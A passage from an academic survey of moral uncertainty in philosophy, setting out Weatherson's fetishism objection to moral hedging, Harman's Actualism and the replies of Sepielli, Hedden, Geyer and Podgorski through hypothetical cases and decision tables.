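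Weatherson concedes that he has no objection to avoiding an act because it might be cowardly or a form of free-riding. These are "thick" moral concepts, which describe an act as well as judging it, whereas "wrong" only judges. But he argues that such risks are usually easy to outweigh. For example, eating meat that one hasn't killed oneself might be cowardly, but that would be a minor vice, and eating such meat probably isn't cowardly. Sepielli answers that murder and gravely wronging someone are thick concepts too, and that the risk of committing murder is hard to outweigh.

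An example from the philosopher Dan Moller shows how little the objection then covers. Frank, the dean of a medical school, must choose between two research plans. All ten members of his ethics committee accept plan B, but four think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank chooses A because it involves slightly less paperwork. Weatherson agrees that this looks terrible, but suggests that the four may know facts about the plan that Frank doesn't, in which case Frank is taking an ordinary factual risk. To isolate moral risk, Weatherson supposes that everyone knows everything relevant about both plans, including that A violates Kant's categorical imperative, and that they disagree only about whether this makes it wrong. He thinks Frank should ignore the four in that case. Few people who worry about eating meat are in the position Frank is in there, because they are more likely to be unsure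 how much a cow's suffering matters.

### Is the motive a fault?

Even if hedging did require de dicto concern, that concern might be harmless. Sepielli points out that Smith criticised people who have no other basic moral motive. Someone could act out of love or fairness when she is confident about what matters, and fall back on wanting to do right when she is not. Tarsney adds the example of a taxpayer who returns an overpaid refund because it is the right thing to do, and most people would think well of her.

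Hicks distinguishes three versions of the charge: hedging from this motive might be impermissible, it might be vicious, or it might merely lack moral worth, earning the person no credit. She answers the third while granting that an act has moral worth only if the person responds to the reasons that justify it. In her view, obstacles create reasons. Roadworks on the way to the shop are a reason to take a longer route, and moral doubt that a person cannot resolve can likewise be a reason to choose a safe option. On this account, someone who hedges for this reason is responding to a moral reason, so a person can accept this view of moral worth and still hedge. Hicks acknowledges that she has not fully defended the existence of such reasons, and Weatherson would deny that doubt about basic morality creates any.

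Hicks also explains why de dicto concern can look so bad. Anthony is wondering whether to set his cat on fire for fun, and says he just wants to do the right thing. Fatima says the same when deciding whether to fail a student for plagiarism, which would be fair but might not be in the student's interest. In Hicks's view, Anthony's concern looks bad because his idea of rightness rules nothing out. Real people who hedge are usually more like Fatima, and may be unsure what they owe to animals because they care about them.

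Hedden defends a narrower version of the objection. He thinks the charge of fetishism is easy to overstate, and suspects that Harman has overstated it. He objects only to the motive involved in hedging, not to wanting to think further about a moral question or to having motives that change with one's moral beliefs. But he relies on Dreier to explain how motives can follow beliefs without fetishism, and Tarsney argues that the same explanation should extend to partial beliefs. If a credence of 0.9 that animals matter can produce a healthy concern for them, it is hard to see why a credence of 0.2 could not produce a weaker one.

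Hedden's exemption for further thought is also open to challenge. He holds that, under the true moral theory, people should often deliberate because doing so brings their beliefs closer to that theory. In reply to a similar suggestion by Weatherson, Sepielli argues that people sometimes ought to think more about a moral question simply because the answer is uncertain, even if their present view is correct. Medical researchers who have guessed correctly what a supplement does still have reason to study it until someone has established its effects.

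### From motives to duties

Sepielli also denies that a bad motive would show the rule to be false. A person's motives may affect how much credit she deserves, but we would not tell her to avoid an otherwise good act because she would do it from a bad motive. Choosing on that basis would be a stranger fetish than the one Weatherson describes. Sepielli also doubts that the motive is good evidence against the rule. When we criticise a rule for encouraging a bad motive, we usually think that the person could have acted from a better one. But Sepielli argues that someone who knows she is in doubt must either follow a rule for dealing with doubt or take a "leap of faith", which seems reckless by her own standards. Weatherson could reply that Martha has an innocent alternative, because she can order the steak simply because she likes it.

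Sepielli accepts hedging mainly because people in doubt need guidance. Weatherson replies that they can be just as unsure which rule for dealing with doubt is correct. In his example, an agent divides her credence among three theories. Negative numbers mark acts that a theory forbids.

| | X (credence 0.5) | Y (credence 0.1) | Z (credence 0.4) | Probability permissible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
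| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

(Weatherson mistakenly gives D an expected value of −2, but this does not affect the ranking.) Lockhart's starting rule selects B and ranks D last, while maximising expected value selects D and ranks B last. The agent cannot decide between the rules, so she avoids both options ranked last and does C, which neither rule selects. Weatherson concludes that every theorist must at some point hold people to a standard they may sincerely reject, and that it is better for that standard to concern what is actually valuable. Tarsney accepts that some norm must apply to people whatever they believe, but thinks it could be a norm of rationality that requires them to act on their own moral judgements.

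### Weatherson's unanswered objections and his later book

Weatherson ends his paper with three objections that he admits he cannot answer well. One is that people engaged in moral reflection seem to want to know what is right as such. He suggests that they are really trying to organise and reconcile the things they already value. Another is that we admire people who make great sacrifices for conscience. He has to say that they are moved by whatever makes the act right, even if they cannot name it and would describe their motive differently. The remaining objection is that if moral doubt works so differently from factual doubt, moral claims may not state facts in the ordinary sense, yet Weatherson wants the moral truth to matter more than anyone's beliefs about it. He thinks these positions are consistent, but does not know how to reconcile them with a robust belief in moral facts.

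*Normative Externalism* (Weatherson 2019) extends the argument to a case with a cautious middle option, like Jill's drug A. As Russell (2020) describes the case in a review of the book, a woman can help her friend obtain an abortion, report the friend to the authorities or do nothing. If abortion is like murder, helping would make her an accomplice, and if it is not, reporting her friend would be a terrible betrayal. Doing nothing avoids both catastrophes. Weatherson still thinks she should either help her friend or report her, depending on which is actually right.

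Weatherson has changed his mind about hypocrisy. In 2014 he considered someone who is almost sure that eating meat is wrong but eats it anyway, and is lucky because it is in fact permissible. He called this person a hypocrite, whose willingness to do what he thinks wrong for a tastier lunch reveals a bad character. In the book Weatherson denies that hypocrisy is a vice. According to Russell, Weatherson's reason is that we would prefer people with terrible principles, such as Robespierre, to fail to live up to them. Russell suggests that hypocrisy may be a vice only when a person's principles are good. That would not restore the earlier criticism of the lucky meat-eater, whose principle is mistaken.

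## Harman and Hedden: does moral doubt change what one ought to do?

Weatherson objects to the motive behind moral hedging, whereas Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, objects to what a duty to hedge would excuse. In her example, a person, B, is 90 per cent sure that failing to do a certain act would be slightly wrong, and 10 per cent sure that doing it would be gravely wrong.

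Intuitively, B should not do it. If the act turned out to be gravely wrong, "I believed it was my duty" would be a poor excuse to offer the victim, because B knowingly took a one-in-ten chance of doing something terrible to meet a minor obligation. Similarly, a homeowner who does not expect a fire still has good reason to buy insurance. Maximising expected moral value also rules out the act if the grave wrong is more than nine times as bad as the slight one.

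Harman rejects this way of thinking, which she calls uncertaintism. It holds that how a person should act depends partly on her moral credences. If Harman is right, nothing of moral importance depends on finding a way to compare the stakes across theories.

### The argument from blame

Harman's argument relies on a link between blame and the subjective ought. In one example, Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is the cure for his illness, but it is poison. Objectively, she ought not to have given it to him, but subjectively she ought to have, so we do not blame her for poisoning him. If she never looked at the bottle, we might blame her for not looking, but Harman counts this as blame for bringing the poisoning about, not for the poisoning itself.

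With the steps behind its first premise written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. According to uncertaintism, people subjectively ought to act as their moral credences direct.
2. So someone who is certain of a false moral view subjectively ought to do what that view requires.
3. A person is blameworthy for an act only if she subjectively ought not to have done it.
4. So, if uncertaintism is true, certainty in a false moral view excuses the wrongs it requires.
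5. Certainty in a false moral view does not excuse them.
6. So uncertaintism is false.

Harman supports the fifth claim with two examples of killers. Max works for a Mafia family and is deeply convinced that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's finances are at risk. Gail, a gang member, is just as convinced that she must avenge a dead comrade by killing someone from a neighbouring gang who was not involved in the death. Both would be ashamed not to kill. Harman thinks they plainly deserve blame, because they know they are killing innocent people.

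The fact that a false belief excuses Anne does not show that one excuses Max. Anne is innocent because she did not know that the drink was poison, and we can explain this without mentioning her moral beliefs. Max knows the corresponding facts about what he is doing. To excuse him, we would have to add that people are blameworthy only if they also believe that those facts make the act wrong, and nothing in Anne's case supports adding this.

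A defender of the excuse could say that Max is to blame only for how he came by his beliefs, perhaps by ignoring good arguments or not thinking hard about morality. Harman replies that this understates his guilt, since he knew at the time that he was killing innocent people. Max may also have thought about morality as much as most people do, listened to the objections and decided that his critics had fallen for a "wimpy" morality. On her account, people are to blame for wrongdoing that comes from caring too little about what in fact matters, such as innocent lives. Believing that such killings are a duty is a way of caring too little, so Max is to blame for his belief as well as his acts.

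Harman claims only to have made it plausible that false moral views never excuse, not to have established it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* surveys the debate over whether wrongdoers deserve blame only if they are aware of doing wrong. Geyer (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Culpability*, suspects that we blame Max and Gail because we assume that their beliefs are unjustified. He is less inclined to blame them the more he imagines that everyone they had reason to trust approved of such killings. He also discusses Glinda, who is considering an abortion. In one variant of her case, she is justifiably confident that abortion is wrong, but it is not, and she has a strong moral reason to have one because giving birth might kill her and leave her other children without a mother. Geyer thinks we would not blame her whether or not she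 had the abortion.

Glinda is a sympathetic figure, but uncertaintism as Harman describes it has to excuse Max as well. To avoid that, an uncertaintist could say that people should follow only their justified moral credences. Harman answers that if other people's word can justify false moral beliefs, it could justify Max's, and he would still be to blame. She adds that a justified belief can itself be blameworthy, since a woman with barely enough evidence to believe that her brother committed a serious crime may still owe him the benefit of the doubt. This will not persuade readers who share Geyer's reaction to a Max raised among people who all approved of such killings.

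### Actualism

On Harman's alternative, Actualism, how a person subjectively ought to act usually depends on the true morality and that person's non-moral beliefs. Harman illustrates this by filling in B's story in different ways.

Barbara, a police officer and a bad shot, has promised her superior that she will practise today. She is 90 per cent sure that the shooting range is empty, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is moving around behind the targets. If the cleaner is there and she shoots, she will very likely hit them, so she obviously should not shoot.

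Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He has been listening to a speaker who claims that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. The speaker does not dispute the facts, so Bob still knows that women are no worse at driving than men. He is 90 per cent sure that he ought to teach Sue and 10 per cent sure that the speaker is right.

If teaching Sue would be wrong enough on the speaker's view, uncertaintism implies that Bob should break his promise. Harman thinks he should keep it, and that Sue could reasonably resent a refusal even if she knew that he was only being cautious. Barbara should be cautious because, for all she knows, she would be killing someone, whereas Bob knows that by refusing he would be limiting Sue's options because she is female.

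Actualism can also recommend the cautious act. Bernard, a slaveholder in the early 1800s, is 90 per cent sure that he has a duty to beat slaves who disobey, but abolitionist speeches have given him some doubt. He should not beat them, and Harman says this is because Bernard knows that he would be beating captive people, not because he has doubts. Cases like Bernard's therefore give hedging less support than they seem to, since most of us already think the cautious option is right.

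Harman draws a parallel with belief. Suppose Mary is convinced that a certain way of reasoning is good and sees that it leads to the conclusion P, but the reasoning is bad and her evidence does not support P. Harman says that Mary should not believe P, even given her confidence in the method. If so, it is not always true that people should believe or do whatever their own principles imply.

Mary's case shows that her opinion of her reasoning does not settle what she should believe, but it might still make some difference. Harman considers George, who reasons well but has a credence of 0.1 that his method is bad, because someone he respects told him it is. It seems plausible that he should be a little less confident in his conclusion. Harman grants this and replies that morality may work differently. Someone could accept everything Harman says about Mary and still think moral doubt has some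 influence on how people should act.

### Does the argument reach Lockhart?

Harman reads Lockhart as telling people to minimise their chances of acting wrongly, and says that her argument can be adapted to his view. Her reading fits his starting rule but not the rule of maximising expected rightness. However, the two rules agree about Max. If he is certain that he must kill, then killing has a probability of 1 of being permissible and the highest expected rightness. The equity principle makes no difference, because there is only one theory to scale. For the same reason, her argument applies equally to Ross's and Sepielli's versions, however well they compare the stakes.

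Lockhart could not avoid this objection by restricting his rules to people who are in doubt. Geyer describes someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, but every theory she takes seriously ranks the same act first. If that act is wrong, any rule based on her credences will still recommend it.

A better defence is that Lockhart's "should" is not a moral one, since he presents his rules as an account of rational action. Given Max's convictions, it might be rational for him to kill, and he might still deserve moral blame for it. Geyer defends this reading of such theories in general. He argues that Harman's objection succeeds only against a small group of views that nobody holds.

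However, Harman takes uncertaintists to think that Bill, a version of B who does not care about morality at all, should also play safe. If, as this defence says, the rules only describe how to pursue the aim of acting rightly, it is not clear why they should apply to Bill.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer by starting with a morally conscientious agent, who tries to find out what is right, prefers doing right to doing wrong, and minds serious wrongs more than slight ones. Ordinary decision theory then determines which choices are rational for her, given her moral credences. When Bill takes a great moral risk, he does what a rational and conscientious person with his credences would not, and in that one respect he acts less than virtuously. The same standard implies that there is something virtuous about Max's killings, because a conscientious person with his convictions would commit them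 too. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept that one can assess how well people's preferences fit their moral beliefs separately from whether those beliefs are true.

They think there is such a standard because of a case like Jill's. A doctor can give a drug to a human patient, give it to a chimpanzee, or split it between them. She is sure that she should maximise total welfare, but she has 50% credence that the chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and 50% that it counts as much as a human's.

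| | Value if only the human counts | Value if both count equally | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the human | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug seems sensible, though it is slightly wrong on both views. The doctor cannot believe that she ought, in the ordinary moral sense, to split it, because she is certain that this is not the best option. If she ought to split it, "ought" must have another sense. According to actualism, she ought to give the whole drug to one patient, but she has no idea which.

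### Sepielli's reply

Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, begins by changing the probabilities that go into the rule. He uses "epistemic probabilities", the chances people mention when they express a degree of confidence, as in "there's a slight chance of rain". Such a claim expresses the credence of the person making it but is not about anyone's credence, so Bob can have a credence of 0.1 in something that has no chance of being true. Sepielli puts the chance that the speaker is right about women at roughly zero, so his rule does not require Bob to break his promise.

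This gives the right answer about Bob, but only when someone else applies the rule. Bob himself would put the chance at one in ten and decide accordingly. Lockhart offered advice for people to follow while they are still unsure, and the rule resembles that less the more it depends on probabilities that differ from their own.

Harman anticipated another reply, that uncertaintists are talking only about what people should do relative to their moral beliefs. She thinks this kind of ought would be uninteresting. In her example, Nora knows that scientists agree that the Earth is more than 6,000 years old, and that Tom says it is not. Relative to Tom's word alone, Nora should agree with him, but that tells us nothing useful about what she should believe. Sepielli agrees about Nora but argues that the probabilities of moral claims are not an arbitrary selection from what a person has to go on. Someone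 who is unsure what is right can still try her best to act rightly, and she needs those probabilities to work out how. Telling her that it depends on which moral theory is true does not help, because she is unsure which one is.

He then distinguishes two orders of subjective rightness. First-order subjective rightness depends on the true moral theory and the probabilities of the facts, as in Actualism, while second-order subjective rightness depends on the probabilities of the moral theories. Similarly, it would be second-order rational for Mary to believe P, but not first-order rational. Sepielli thinks no overall verdict combines the two orders, and nobody needs one. Someone certain of a moral theory will think the orders agree, and someone uncertain cannot guide herself by first-order rightness.

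This lets Sepielli condemn Mary's reasoning and still say something in its favour. But he has given up the claim that moral credences determine what a person ought to do overall, which was much of what Harman wanted to deny. They now disagree mostly about whether the second-order ought matters.

The idea of a best try also requires the person to be certain which act is her best try, but she may be unsure how to deal with moral doubt. Sepielli replies that different rules for dealing with it can lead to the same act. Suppose she has a credence of 0.8 that she should hedge, which favours act B, and of 0.2 that she should follow the more likely moral theory, which favours act A. If the stakes are equal under both rules, she should do B whether she follows the more likely rule or hedges between the two. But she now has to compare stakes across rules, which may be no easier than comparing them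 across moral theories.

### Why have a super-subjective ought?

Hedden asks what purpose an ought that is sensitive to moral doubt would serve. He gives three reasons for having a subjective ought as well as an objective one, and illustrates them with a case in which the pills you give a friend for his headache are poison. First, you may be unable to find out that the pills are poison. Second, being told not to give your friend poison doesn't help if you think the pills are painkillers. Third, you are not to blame for his death if your ignorance is not your fault.

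Hedden doubts that moral uncertainty gives us the same reasons. If the fundamental moral truths are a priori, meaning that people can know them by thought alone, then in principle anyone can discover them. He also thinks the true moral theory already explains why people should reflect further, so the only guidance a super-subjective ought would add is advice on hedging. He suspects that wanting such advice is fetishistic.

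Philosophers also disagree about whether moral ignorance excuses people. Hedden finds Harman's view less compelling when the stakes are small, and notes that vegetarians seldom feel much resentment towards friends who eat meat. But that may be because we are reluctant to blame people for things we could easily imagine doing ourselves.

Even if moral ignorance excuses people, it does not follow that there is a sense of "ought" that depends on it. An abusive upbringing can excuse a man's violence, at least in part, but there is no sense in which he ought to have been violent. Likewise, we may excuse Glinda for continuing the pregnancy without thinking that she ought to continue it, which limits what her case could show.

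Hedden calls his argument tentative. He admits that one of the three reasons might apply to moral doubt after all, or that there might be others he has not considered. His conclusion is mainly about the burden of proof. He thinks we should assume that there is no super-subjective ought until someone shows why we need one.

The appeal to a priori knowledge is the weakest part of this argument. Hedden acknowledges that some philosophers deny that moral truths are a priori, and that a priori truths need not be obvious. But there is a problem even if moral truths are a priori, because doubt about an a priori truth can affect what a person ought to do. Imagine a nurse who can open a medicine cabinet at once by entering the ten-thousandth digit of pi. If she enters the wrong digit, the cabinet will lock for a week and her patient will die. If she waits an hour for the key, the patient will only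 be uncomfortable. She could in principle work out the digit by thought alone, but she does not know it, and it would be reckless to guess. Hedden therefore needs some further difference between doubts about arithmetic and doubts about morality, which would have to come from his charge of fetishism.

### When factual beliefs depend on moral ones

Actualism and Hedden's view both assume that we can work out what a person should do from her factual credences alone, without her moral ones. Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, argues that this assumption fails when her factual and moral credences are connected. They can be connected in quite ordinary ways. For example, if you know that a wise friend spends her Saturdays on the worthiest cause, where you expect to find her will depend on which cause you think is worthiest.

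In his main, less ordinary example, an honest angel who knows what is good brings Heloise a box and tells her that something good will happen if she opens it. She can hear that it contains either an azzip or a buzzip, both rare creatures. Her credence is evenly split between two theories about the value of releasing them.

| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing an azzip | +1 | −2 |
| Releasing a buzzip | −2 | +1 |

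If Theory A is true, the angel must have brought an azzip, and if Theory B is true, a buzzip. Either way, opening the box is good, so Heloise should clearly open it. But her credence that the box contains an azzip is 0.5. If Theory A is true and we ignore her moral credences, the expected value of opening the box is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2), or −0.5, so she should leave it shut.

Changing how Heloise weighs risks would not help. Podgorski imagines a second case in which an equally honest devil brings the box and says that opening it will be bad. Her credences about the contents are the same as before, so a rule based only on those credences must treat the two boxes alike.

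The rule that Hedden attributes to Lockhart fails too. Opening the angel's box has an expected value of −0.5 on each theory, so the average of the two is also −0.5. But the rule is easy to repair by calculating an act's value on each theory with the factual credences one would have if that theory were true. Opening the angel's box is then worth 1 on both theories, and opening the devil's box is worth −2 on both. Podgorski notes that the version Sepielli defended in 2009 already avoids the problem.

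Hedden might reply that Heloise should not be unsure about the theories, because her evidence supports the true one. Podgorski thinks this demands too much, since moral questions are hard and we do not usually call people irrational for being unsure about them. In a similar case, an oracle tells Arthur that pressing a button is morally required, and his bad moral views lead him to conclude that pressing it will do one of several things that are in fact wrong. Actualism implies that he should not press it, and Harman accepts this uncomfortable result.

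Heloise's case does not show that anyone should hedge, because she runs no moral risk by opening the angel's box. Harman could allow that people should do what they know to be right even when they do not know why it is right, in which case Heloise should open the box. Max would still have no excuse, because he does not know that he ought to kill. Bob would also have no excuse if he broke his promise to Sue.
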